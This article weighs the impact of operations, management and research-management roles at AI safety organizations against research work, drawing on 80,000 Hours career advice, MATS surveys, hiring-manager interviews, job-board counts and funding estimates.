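# Are operations and management roles at AI safety organizations as impactful as research?

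## What the roles are and what it means to compare their impact

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Research is its best-known part, but the nonprofits, institutes and training programs that do the research also need people to hire staff, pay them, run fellowships, organize conferences and decide which projects to drop. Operations, management and research management jobs make up the field's support roles. Someone who could plausibly do either research or support work has to ask which would do more to reduce the risk.

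80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, argues that support roles are neglected and that a shortage of people to fill them is slowing the field. Critics respond that plenty of capable people already apply for many of these jobs, so one more applicant changes little. Others think senior researchers, who can set a direction and train newcomers, are scarcer than good managers.

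Much of this argument is on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. 80,000 Hours, which came out of the same movement, also runs candidate searches for employers, so it is in touch with hiring managers and has a professional interest in the posts they struggle to fill. MATS, a program with offices in Berkeley and London, trains AI safety researchers under experienced mentors. It employs research managers and publishes studies of the field's hiring needs.

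### What people in support roles do

A chief operating officer (COO) helps an organization's other leaders make strategic decisions, then builds the systems to implement them, such as those for pay, hiring and management structure. One expert interviewed for *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, an August 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, compared the job to that of a strategy consultant who stays on to carry out the plan. At a small nonprofit, the COO may personally lead a hiring round or run an event. As the organization grows, the COO might hire a director of operations to manage particular functions.

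A chief of staff works for one leader, usually the chief executive, and reduces that person's workload. Some sit in on most meetings, manage the leader's inbox and act as a sounding board. Others take over some of the leader's duties, such as managing a few employees. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that leading a hiring round and drafting public statements had mattered partly because it freed the chief executive to work on more urgent strategic questions.

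Recruiting leads learn who is in the field and what each person could do well. They approach promising people directly, design work tests, and manage the hiring round. They can also help other employers by referring runners-up to them. A program manager runs a fellowship, workshop or publication from first proposal to final evaluation, often designing it with experts from inside or outside the organization.

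Research managers work closest to the research. They plan and supervise other people's projects, set goals, review drafts and help when someone gets stuck. Daniel Filan, who earned a doctorate in AI and then decided against a research career, says his work at MATS is mostly talking with trainees (called scholars) and their mentors, and helping them communicate with each other. His colleague Jeffrey Heninger, a former plasma physicist, describes the job as somewhere between researcher and teacher. Some of his scholars want help with the details of their topic, some want a schedule, and some mainly want someone to talk to about the strain of an intensive program.

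Sources differ on how much research background research managers need. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* lists project managers, people managers and executive coaches as potentially excellent research managers, and says that research managers often don't need to be great researchers themselves. MATS asks for domain knowledge and research experience, and says its research managers often hold advanced degrees in technical subjects. They can both be right if the job requires familiarity with research but not excellence in it, though the MATS standard would still rule out many executive coaches.

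Junior operations staff handle day-to-day tasks, which in one week might include expense claims, a visa application, catering for a retreat and a broken internet connection. An executive assistant answers a senior colleague's email and stands in at lower-stakes meetings. Skill can make more difference in this work than the list suggests. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, a colleague asks for a document to be put in the shared drive. A good staff member does it quickly, while an outstanding one also asks why the colleague lacked access and changes the filing conventions so that nobody has to ask again.

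Job titles don't show whether a role is hard ops or soft ops. Hard ops are specialist functions such as finance, law and human resources. Even small AI safety organizations almost always assign payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants so the COO can focus on other work. Soft ops, such as program or talent management, require judgment about the field, for example about which researchers a fellowship should admit or which partner organizations share its aims. People in AI safety call this working knowledge "context". A person can easily have context without mission alignment, which means caring about the goal, or vice versa. 80,000 Hours says that employers usually ask for less of either when a role has a narrow, well-defined scope, such as building an IT system.

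Seniority makes at least as much difference. 80,000 Hours describes a top senior candidate as someone who led operations while a staff grew from a handful to 30 or more, or from 30 to 100 or more. For junior posts, it considers operations experience useful but unnecessary. Forum writers use "generalist" for people who run projects, programs and teams without specializing in research. The term covers both senior and junior staff, so a claim about generalists can be true of a COO but not of an office manager.

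Junior staff sometimes become senior staff. Malo Bourgon joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, to do operations and is now its chief executive. Carrick Flynn joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on a three-week contract as an office manager and later became assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he did research management. These cases are weak evidence about the usual career, because 80,000 Hours picked them out and the organizations were growing fast at the time. But they do mean that the value of a junior post includes the value of whatever it leads to. 80,000 Hours warns that moving from operations into research does not normally work, and advises people who want to end up in research not to start in operations.

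### Four meanings of "as impactful as research"

Impact here means how much a person's work reduces the risks from AI. Nobody can measure that directly, and people who argue about it often compare different quantities. They may mean the average value of everyone in a role, or marginal impact, which is the difference made by one more person. They may have in mind an additional person of a given skill, perhaps an outstanding one, or they may be asking which job a particular reader should take.

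A hypothetical institute shows how far the answers can diverge. It has ten researchers and two operations staff, and produces 100 units of useful research a year. If both operations staff left, unpaid bills and lapsed visas would cut output to 40 units, so the pair account for 60 units, or 30 each. Without the researchers there would be no research, so they account for all 100 units, or 10 each. On average value, an operations employee has three times the impact of a researcher. The two totals add up to more than 100 because the institute needs both groups, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

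Now suppose the institute has money for one more post. An eleventh researcher would add 8 units, while a third operations person would add only 4, because the office already runs well. Which hire would add more depends on the institute's bottleneck, the input whose shortage currently limits what it can do. If the two operations staff were so overstretched that new researchers waited months for contracts, the eleventh researcher would add very little and the third operations person would add a great deal.

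The candidates' skill can reverse the answer again. For example, an exceptional operations candidate might add 20 units by rebuilding the hiring process and bringing in good researchers much sooner, while an exceptional researcher would add 15. Operations adds more at this skill level because the job is a multiplier, a role whose value comes from raising other people's output, and in this example that output could still rise a lot.

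Finally, take one reader who would add 12 units as a researcher and 3 in operations. Her personal fit, meaning how well her abilities and temperament suit each job, is better for research. She also has to consider replaceability, the extent to which the next-best candidate would have achieved the same. If the next-best candidate for the research post would add 10 units, she makes a difference of only 2 by taking it. If the operations post would otherwise stay empty, she makes a difference of 3 there. On these numbers she should go into operations, although she is four times as productive in research.

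80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning in its advice on comparative advantage. It advises readers to compare themselves, in each line of work, with the other people who might take the job. A person can be better at research than most of those people and have an even larger advantage over them in operations. Being good at research is therefore not enough reason to choose it, though readers who are good at it tend to think so. One of its examples is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has a doctorate and began as a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute before becoming executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

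The last of the four questions is the one that matters to someone choosing a career. The average value of these roles is hardly relevant, because the applicant is not deciding whether AI safety organizations should have them at all. An institute would fall apart without its operations staff, as people often point out in defense of these careers, but that does not show whether it needs one more of them.

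### What 80,000 Hours has advised since 2018

80,000 Hours first made its case about effective altruism organizations in general. *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018) argued that operations was among the highest-impact work in the effective altruism and existential risk communities "right now". It relied largely on a 2017 survey of leaders across the movement and on input from 12 people who had worked in such roles. Some of the 12 came from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on AI risk, but the survey was not specifically about AI safety. The leaders cited generalist researchers as a need of their own organizations more often than either managers or operations staff. They also put a money value on recent hires, but the survey did not separate those values by role.

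The advice was for people who shared the movement's values, including those who had never worked in operations and assumed they would be bad at it. Interest seems to have faded since. *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, a forum post written after a year of operations work, reports that people had discussed these careers widely a couple of years earlier but were discussing them less by the time of the post.

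In notes added to the article in 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours said that new funding had increased the need for operations staff and directed readers to newer surveys, but it left the 2017 figures in place. In the opening summary of the article, now titled *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, 80,000 Hours tells readers that operations could be their highest-impact option if they are a good fit. This advice for well-suited readers is a more modest claim than Todd and Duda's original thesis, which was about what the roles were worth at a particular moment.

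In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to advanced AI because it judged that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involve helping the arrival of human-level AI go well. Its advice on support roles shifted to AI safety too.

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from January 2026, is a short newsletter post based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. It calls research management a substantial bottleneck because the job requires some familiarity with the research, interpersonal skill and management experience, and people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research themselves. The post also calls for executives, founders, communicators and mid-career professionals, and says that people who have managed and grown a team of more than 30 could make a big difference even without much direct experience of AI. Part of its case for mid-career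 people is that as organizations delegate more work to AI, they will need experienced managers to check the output and coordinate mixed teams of people and machines. The post lists operations and management last, as "support" roles, which 80,000 Hours considers neglected because they seem less exciting than working on the problem directly.

The post went to general readers and encourages them to consider these jobs even if they aren't a perfect fit. Its evidence is thin. 80,000 Hours gives no figures to support Kidd's account and says only that other leaders tell it similar things. Kidd runs an organization that hires research managers, so he has a good view of the shortage but also a reason to want more applicants.

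In *Building the field of AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours in April 2026, Gertler recommended fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for AI safety and creating the infrastructure they work in. It includes research management and event organizing. He asked for no particular experience or credentials. He also recommended fieldbuilding to people who would be strong in other AI safety roles, saying that many people had left promising careers in technical research or policy and done more good as fieldbuilders. This comes closer than most of 80,000 Hours' advice to a direct claim that a capable researcher should consider switching.

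80,000 Hours' August 2026 review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, is for a narrower audience, mainly people with several years of management and strategy experience, ideally at a fast-growing startup or nonprofit. 80,000 Hours expects philanthropists to offer the field tens of billions of dollars in the coming years, and doubts that organizations can use the money well without senior people to run them. One nonprofit it knows of plans to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year. It also cites two surveys in which employers named senior management and operations posts as the hardest to fill. Experience alone is usually not enough to get hired, so 80,000 Hours advises most candidates to learn about AI safety first. It warns that employers turn down people with impressive careers who cannot show that they understand an organization's priorities.

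In a short section near the end, 80,000 Hours says junior readers should be optimistic, because many organizations cannot find experienced managers who share their outlook and instead train and promote their own early-career staff. One expert said they would give up several years of management experience in a candidate for someone who could clearly stand in for the organization's leaders on questions of strategy. For advice on how to start, 80,000 Hours refers junior readers to the 2018 operations article.

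## How operations and management can multiply research

The main argument for support roles is that the people in them help others do more research. This effect is larger when they support more researchers or better ones, so a good manager can add more research than an additional researcher would.

Suppose a manager supports *n* researchers, each producing *q* units of useful research a year, and makes each one more productive by a fraction *r*. She adds *n* × *q* × *r* units, while one more researcher of the same quality would add *q*, so the manager adds more whenever *n* × *r* is greater than 1. She therefore has to make each researcher more than 5% more productive if she supports 20 of them, or more than 20% if she supports five.

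The researchers' quality cancels out of that comparison, but it matters if a manager would be a weaker researcher than the people she manages. If each of five colleagues produces three times as much research as she would, making them about 7% more productive adds more than doing research herself.

### Ways to raise researchers' output

The simplest way for operations staff to multiply research is to take on researchers' other work. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers at MIRI spend more than 95% of their work time on research, and credits the operations team. Assistants and chiefs of staff also free up time for senior people, who otherwise spend most of it in meetings.

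Evidence from other fields is thin. In Midlands Innovation's *PRISMS Research Enablers* (2022), a British study of project managers and similar university staff, academics said these colleagues freed their time for the work that needed it most. This is self-reported, and more free time does not guarantee better research. Stanton's *Why employee training pays companies twice* (2026) has firmer numbers, but from a less similar setting. After a training program at a government agency in Colombia, frontline staff completed 10% more work over 12 weeks than they had a year earlier. They also emailed their managers for help less often, and the managers got more of their own work done. So competent colleagues can free up senior people's time, at least in an office where work is easy to count.

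Research managers can also take over part of a mentor's supervision. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a trial with one mentor, Ethan Perez. A MATS employee met each of his scholars every week, asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and sent him a written summary. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of his one-to-one check-ins. MATS then made this its standard model, replacing optional coaching sessions that did not usually involve the mentor.

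This kind of help can give mentors more time for their own research or let them take on more scholars. Almost all the mentors (95%) said that an additional scholar would take time away from their own projects. But MATS was short of money that winter and most mentors got fewer scholars than they had asked for, so extra supervision capacity would not have added many places.

Better hiring may matter more than either, since it determines who does the research. Ryan Kidd said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that 275 people had applied to be mentors in one summer program and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. Thirty outside advisers reviewed the applications, and MATS staff made the final choice among the middle half. Daniel Filan, a research manager, ran the selection process for about a year and a half. 80,000 Hours points out that policies on pay and hiring at an ordinary employer affect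 whether the best people join and stay.

Finally, support staff prevent failures. Amy Willey Labenz took an operations job at MIRI in 2009 instead of working as an attorney, and dealt with its compliance problems. She says she is now convinced it was the most valuable thing she could have done. According to 80,000 Hours, an organization of five people can often manage with few systems, but one with 30 usually can't.

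### What MATS scholars and mentors reported

The closest thing to a direct estimate of *r* comes from the same winter program, which had 63 scholars. Rocket and colleagues asked scholars how much more they had accomplished because of research management. Their mean answer was 14% and their median 10%. Mentors gave a mean of 12% and a median of 10%. At 14%, a manager would have to support just over seven scholars to add as much as one extra scholar would, before counting any benefit to the scholars' mentors.

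Scholars also reported gaining 1,200 productive hours in total over the ten weeks, and mentors 130. Together that is about as many hours as three full-time employees would work in that period. If MATS employed more research managers than that, the managers worked more hours than they saved, although an hour of a mentor's time is probably worth more than an hour of a manager's. Scholars gained 21 hours on average, but the median was only 10. One experienced researcher who was working alone thought the meetings were mostly not a great use of time.

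MATS also asked how large a grant people would have accepted in place of research management. The median answer was $1,000 for scholars and $3,000 for mentors.

Some of this help would have come from elsewhere. Every mentor who answered said they could have provided some of it themselves, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would have stepped in and done it better.

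All these figures are guesses by people imagining a program they had not experienced, and most of these people liked their research managers. The figures make an effect of around 10% plausible, which is enough for the multiplier argument to hold in a large program but not in a team of four.

### When organizations start to need managers

If managers are worth more in larger teams, employers should want them more as their teams grow. MATS heard roughly this in the winter and spring of 2024, when it anonymously interviewed 31 senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and other experts. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, the resulting MATS report, sorts people who do technical safety work into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who open up new lines of research. Iterators are strong experimenters who advance existing ones. Amplifiers, whose impact MATS called "multiplicative",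 know enough to be useful researchers but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating.

Organizations with fewer than ten staff had little need for Amplifiers because they were usually short of money and their founders could do the managing. As organizations approached 20 staff, they strongly needed Amplifiers to manage staff, projects and research. MATS ranked Amplifiers above Iterators for organizations with 10 to 30 staff. Several of the growing organizations said that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they preferred to hire someone cooperative and leave the vision to their existing leaders.

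The study is better evidence for research management than for operations. Kidd told Haimes that the closest equivalent to an Amplifier in the technology industry is a technical program manager, who needs to understand what the engineers are doing. Even an excellent finance director isn't an Amplifier in this sense. Kidd thinks effective altruists have been wrong to call everything other than research "operations".

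The interviews were also about what employers wanted, which is not the same as impact. An EA Forum commenter pointed out that the hundredth person working on a research direction will probably find the easiest discoveries already made. A member of the MATS team replied that many interviewees had asked for combinations, such as 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. MATS believed a lack of managers was the main thing stopping many research programs from taking on more people.

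MATS found that the safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted Iterators more than Amplifiers. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally, disagreed in the comments and quoted the team's April 2024 update. The team had called managers its most important open role and said that management capacity was likely to limit its growth. Anthropic says in a job advertisement for the team that the manager works alongside a research lead, turns research ideas into concrete goals, oversees the work and runs the hiring pipeline. It adds that few things can speed up the research more than great managers. Employers tend to praise the jobs they advertise, but the team had no obvious reason to ask for managers if it preferred researchers.

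### How much of a team's output depends on its manager

The MATS reply to Anthropic estimates that one manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. In a sense, she is responsible for about half of her team's output, which makes her worth 2.5 to 5 employees, provided that the organization could not have hired those researchers without her.

If a manager supervises eight researchers who each produce one unit of research a year, she gets credit for 4 units under the MATS rule. If nobody else could supervise them, the organization would not have hired them, and its output would be 8 units lower without her. If existing staff could supervise five of them, it would be 3 units lower. Both figures differ from 4 because the rule's "half" is a way of sharing credit, not an estimate of what would happen without her.

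As at the hypothetical institute, each side looks indispensable because the team would lose all 8 units if it lost either the manager or the researchers. Game theorists often divide the credit using the Shapley value, which is the average amount a person's arrival adds across every possible order in which the nine people could join. On average, half of the researchers are already there when the manager arrives, so she gets 4 units and each researcher gets half a unit. These shares add up to the 8 units produced, but they do not measure what would be lost if the manager took another job.

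To decide that, she needs the 8 or the 3. A ninth researcher would add at most one unit, and possibly nothing if nobody had time to supervise the work, so even 3 units is a lot by comparison. The loss could also be more than 3, because existing staff would have to give up some of their research to supervise five people. If they gave up 2 units, her absence would reduce output by 5.

Other factors reduce her impact. Researchers whom one organization can't take on may do useful work at another, so the field loses less than the organization does. If the organization can afford only two more salaries, her ability to supervise eight people makes little difference. Many organizations promote managers from within, as the MATS reply noted, and then lose some of the research those people used to do. The calculation also assumes that nobody nearly as good would have taken her job.

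### The 2017 valuations

The 2017 survey behind 80,000 Hours' first article on operations tried to express the value of staff in money. It asked 38 respondents, mostly at effective altruism organizations, how much money would have exactly made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three more years.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) reports a median answer of $1.0 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior hire. The means were $7.6 million and $1.2 million. Without one outlier, the senior mean fell to $3.6 million. Giving more weight to larger organizations raised the senior mean to $12.8 million, or $4.1 million without the outlier. The median is the safer guide because a single answer can change the mean this much.

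Even the medians are rough. 80,000 Hours expected that many respondents had given a gut reaction, and noted that many had answered another of the harder questions the wrong way round. It also warned that recent hires had already been selected and partly trained, so the figures overstated the value of an additional new person. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) asked the same questions a year later and got similar answers. This made 80,000 Hours more confident in the 2017 results, though leaders' opinions could be stable and still be wrong.

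The larger problem for comparing research with support work is that the survey results aren't broken down by role. 80,000 Hours tried to fill this gap by asking two people who hired and managed operations staff. Kyle Scott, then at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, valued a good operations hire at $300,000 for a junior role and $5 million for a senior one. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute said an excellent hire would be toward the high end of the survey results, including the multimillion-dollar figures. He added that a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year in grants.

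Scott's junior figure is close to the survey's median for all junior hires, while his senior figure is five times the senior median but below the mean. These guesses suggest that some employers valued operations staff and researchers on a similar scale, at a time when many outsiders thought of operations as second-tier work. But they come from only two people, so they can't establish that operations staff were worth more than researchers.

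### When multiplying adds little

Good operations may prevent large losses without producing large gains. A commenter on the EA Forum gave the example of accounting. An organization with bad accounts doesn't know how much money it has and makes poor decisions, but excellent accounts don't lead to much more research than competent ones. Preventing a disaster is as valuable as producing the amount of research that would have been lost, but an outstanding accountant adds little if an adequate one would also have prevented it.

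This objection to the multiplier argument is strong for finance, payroll and compliance, but weaker for jobs in which an exceptional person can make something new happen. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference, which took mostly operational skill to organize, got work on AI safety and strategy moving. He thought it had probably mattered more than any single recent piece of research. Hiring is similar, because one excellent researcher can be worth far more than an adequate one.

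A manager's impact also depends on the value of the research she speeds up. In the algebra, if *q* is zero, she adds nothing, however much faster her team works. If the research does more to make AI powerful than to make it safe, *q* is negative and a better manager does more harm. AI safety researchers disagree about which directions are promising, and experienced people who can judge them are scarce, so a manager cannot assume her team's work is valuable. In the winter program, 52% of scholars' presentations were on interpretability. Rocket and colleagues afterward planned to move MATS away from concentrating so heavily on one area. Its research managers had spent the winter speeding up a mix of projects that MATS later considered unbalanced.

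Support staff can sometimes influence the direction of the research they support. Filan helped decide which mentors MATS accepted, and one scholar said that a research manager had encouraged them to think about how their project would reduce risk. Someone in payroll has much less say, so choosing the right organization may matter more for them than being unusually good at the job.

An extra layer of management has drawbacks. Its salaries could have paid for researchers, its meetings take up researchers' time, and information can get lost as it passes through. In the winter program, one research manager could not answer a scholar's questions about applying for an extension, so the mentor had to contact the people in charge. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. Some research managers come from other fields; *About my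 Job* is by one who had spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services. That background may prepare someone very well to keep a project on schedule, but a manager who cannot judge a technical problem has to pass it back to the mentor, which takes up time the manager was supposed to save.

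## Which roles AI safety organizations find hardest to fill

A manager adds most to an organization that lacks one, so the case for support roles depends on how many organizations lack people to fill them. Several groups asked employers about this in 2025 and 2026. Employers mostly agreed that experienced people were hard to find, but they disagreed about what kind of experience was needed.

### What employers told 80,000 Hours and BlueDot

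In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organizations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists four kinds of people employers had trouble finding: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens with context.

Only the first of these is a support role. A Mandarin speaker or a European citizen could be a researcher or an office manager. The list doesn't include researchers as a category, which is mild evidence that employers had less trouble finding them. But the newsletter was written for job hunters and gives no counts, so we can't tell whether three leaders mentioned chiefs of staff or 20 did. Barnes also told readers that they didn't need ten years of experience to contribute.

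In its August 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours cited two surveys, its own and a grantmaker's, that pointed more clearly to support roles as the hardest to fill. Organizations had the most trouble finding chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior program or people managers.

80,000 Hours doesn't name the grantmaker, say how many organizations answered, or give any figures, and neither survey's data appear to be public. Its own survey is probably the one from 2025. If so, the review's list is quite different from the one Barnes published, which had one management job and three profiles that the review leaves out. Barnes described the skill that chiefs of staff need as organization-building, so 80,000 Hours may have grouped several job titles under that skill, or used answers it never published. Two surveys with the same result would be good evidence if they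 were independent, but the same few dozen leaders may have answered both.

In the review's one direct comparison with research, an expert told 80,000 Hours that good program managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested.

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, got a different answer from more than ten hiring managers at organizations doing technical research, policy work and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that their main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. It profiles an engineer, a research lead, a communications lead and a policy lead as examples of such people, but no operations manager. Because the profiles are only examples, that omission is weak evidence against a shortage in operations. The hiring managers' answers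 do suggest that employers may be short of senior people in general, and that a survey about any senior job will find a shortage.

### The shortage of senior researchers

The most detailed recent interviews suggest that research roles are the hardest to fill. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to update its 2024 study of what employers wanted. It concluded that technical organizations were mainly constrained by a lack of senior researchers who could mentor and supervise junior ones.

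A senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so organizations hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. They also rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire takes up supervision time they can't spare. As a result, promising juniors can't get hired and don't become the senior researchers the field is short of.

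This supports the case for research managers, up to a point. Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision and each junior colleague needs two, one on plans and obstacles and one on whether the research is heading somewhere useful. She can supervise five people, or ten if a research manager takes over the hour on plans and obstacles. A second research manager wouldn't raise that number, because the remaining hour requires her own judgment.

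The findings are less favorable to operations. An operations director who spared the same researcher two hours of budget meetings a week would make room for one more junior colleague, or two if a research manager was already in place. That would help, but it wouldn't turn a shortage of experienced researchers into a surplus. Operations could matter more at some of the larger organizations in the study, which could supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

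MATS Research also found growing demand for Amplifiers, especially in governance and policy, but employers still strongly preferred Iterators, the experimenters, for technical research. MATS Research thought that training people who could set new research agendas might be more valuable for the field than employers' preferences or sheer numbers would suggest.

This is the best argument that the field still needs exceptional researchers, and many advocates of support roles accept it. They think an additional researcher of ordinary ability adds less than one used to, but they exempt perhaps the top tenth. They therefore disagree with people who favor research mostly about the value of adding researchers below that level.

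One person, John Teichman, conducted every interview for the study and wrote the report, which presents his impressions rather than counts. He spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. MATS trains researchers, so the organizations it knows best are probably the ones that hire them.

Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed everything she could find on the field's hiring needs from roughly the previous three years. She concluded that the shortages in technical research and operations were both real. Technical research lacked senior people, and research managers were particularly hard to find. Operations was among the hardest categories to fill, especially head of operations and chief of staff roles. She argued that an organization might be able to hire several more researchers once it had a good head of operations.

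Her evidence on senior operations came from unpublished data and five unpublished interviews with people who do that work. She found no systematic data on whether the field lacked leaders, and no solid evidence that it lacked founders. She warned that most of her review drew heavily on MATS and Ryan Kidd, who was also the main source for 80,000 Hours' January 2026 post on overlooked roles. Fewer people have therefore independently observed a shortage of research managers than the number of articles describing one suggests.

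### Whether the field trains too many researchers

The larger number of research training programs could explain why employers find researchers more easily than managers. In April 2026, the organizers of the Generator Residency, a new three-month program for generalists, estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programs for other kinds of work would train around 300.

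The same organizers estimate that the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. If the true ratio is about ten to one, training seven or eight researchers for every other trainee is roughly in proportion to the existing jobs. The counts would indicate a shortage only if organizations now needed a different mix of staff. The organizers believe they do, based on two years of running training programs, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

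They declined to say whether generalists have more impact than researchers, and claimed only that a lack of generalists is what currently limits the field. But if that is true, one more generalist adds more than one more researcher of similar ability, so they were still making a claim about marginal impact. They left open how much each group contributes on average, which matters much less to someone choosing a job.

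Other writers on the EA Forum argue that the training system also puts people in the wrong jobs. Research fellowships reject more than 95% of applicants, so those who get in have shown research ability and commitment. They tend to stay in the field, and some later run organizations or work in policy, where they may be using their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly misses the standard for research might have been outstanding at running an organization, but leaves because they see no other way in. Employers may then prefer former fellows even for management jobs, because employers know what a research fellowship involves.

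Nobody has measured how many good managers the field loses this way. One experienced hiring manager replied that he could train a researcher to be an adequate people manager, but couldn't give a manager from outside the field enough technical understanding to set priorities. That is a good reason to recruit research managers from research fellowships, but a much weaker reason to look there for someone to run finance and hiring.

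Supporters of the argument have cited *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025), in which leadership, policy expertise and media skills ranked as the most valuable to recruit for. The survey questioned 25 people who had attended a meeting of effective altruism leaders, not AI safety employers. A shorter version sent to other organizations in the movement got only seven replies. The organizers' summary, *Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, describes the 39 attendees as leaders of community-building organizations and projects. Because respondents were judging what effective altruism as a whole needed, and policy expertise isn't a support role, the ranking is weak evidence on whether an AI safety institute needs a chief operating officer more than a senior researcher.

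### What job postings can and can't show

Counting job postings avoids some of the problems with asking leaders for their impressions. The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with one or more of the main skills it requires, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Skill tag | All 3,654 postings | 349 leadership postings |
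|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 8.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Operations | about 15–19% | 35.5% |
| Management | 14% | 52.4% |
| Strategy | 12.2% (since June 2024) | 27.2% |

The figure for operations is a range because 80,000 Hours filed strategy jobs under operations until mid-2024. At the higher figure, about 29% of all postings were tagged operations, management or both. Only 4% were tagged both research and management, the combination closest to research management.

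Leadership postings here are those with words such as "chief", "head" or "director" in the title. Only 8.6% of them had a research tag, which suggests that employers don't usually advertise for a researcher when they want someone to run an organization. But leaders may still need to know the research, since the tags cover only the most important skills. The title search also misses many senior researchers, who often have titles like "research lead" or "principal scientist".

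The 43% also doesn't show that researchers are scarcer than managers. An organization might fill ten advertised research jobs within a month but search for a chief operating officer for a year. The board would show ten research postings and one in operations, even though the operations job was much harder to fill. Organizations also fill many senior posts through personal contacts without advertising them. Measuring scarcity would require data on how long each post stayed open, how many good candidates applied, and whether the employer raised the salary or gave up.

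The number of postings is no better as a measure of value, because an institute needs only one chief operating officer, however much difference that person makes. 80,000 Hours also lists only jobs it considers promising, so the totals partly reflect its opinion of which work matters.

A count of the jobs open on one day comes slightly closer to measuring scarcity, because posts that are hard to fill stay open longer and so are more likely to be counted. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles, such as chief of staff, director or principal, and only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers. Employers and applicants interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* confirmed that some senior posts stay open for months. But senior jobs take longer to fill in most fields, and a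 "principal" may well be a researcher. The snapshot fits a shortage of senior people better than a shortage of operations staff in particular.

### How more money could change the shortage

Spending on AI safety seems to have roughly tripled in a year. Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, keeps a table of the field's main funders, and the amounts listed add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

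80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. If even a small share went to AI safety, many organizations could grow too large for their founders to do all the managing.

AI safety funders are short of people to decide where money should go, so it may not reach organizations soon. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, often hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026). Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He says that without that person the money would usually sit unspent for another year.

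Some readers doubted this, including one who could immediately think of five organizations that could each use another $10 million well. Muehlhauser answered that good organizations may fall below Coefficient Giving's standard for additional money, or may not have been investigated yet. If he is right, grantmaking may be a tighter bottleneck than either research or support roles.

His account also includes some direct evidence for management. Coefficient Giving has hired several successful grantmakers straight from university, but says it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers for them. In a job advertisement, it described two chief of staff posts and a similar senior job as at least as impactful as its grantmaking roles. It had a reason to make those jobs sound attractive, but doing so could have drawn applicants away from the grantmaking roles, which it wanted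 to fill just as badly.

More money should increase demand for staff but also eventually reduce the shortage. Higher salaries can attract managers from other fields, and new programs can train beginners. Junior shortages could ease fairly quickly. The Generator Residency, for example, planned to take 15 to 30 people in the summer of 2026 and hoped to place most of those looking for work within a year. The senior shortage will probably last longer, because a three-month program can't give someone the experience of growing an organization from 30 staff to 100. 80,000 Hours expects the senior shortage to get worse as funding grows.

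### How AI could change it

AI is also changing the demand for researchers. Most of the technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed expected AI to take over more of the everyday work of running experiments. They thought Connectors, who open up new lines of research, would become more valuable within two years. Over two to five years, they expected to need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research and strategic judgment, interpersonal skills, and the ability to direct AI systems.

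MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so these forecasts have no track record. They may also underestimate the pace of change, since by May 2026 Muehlhauser was reporting that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to automate all of AI research and development within a year or two.

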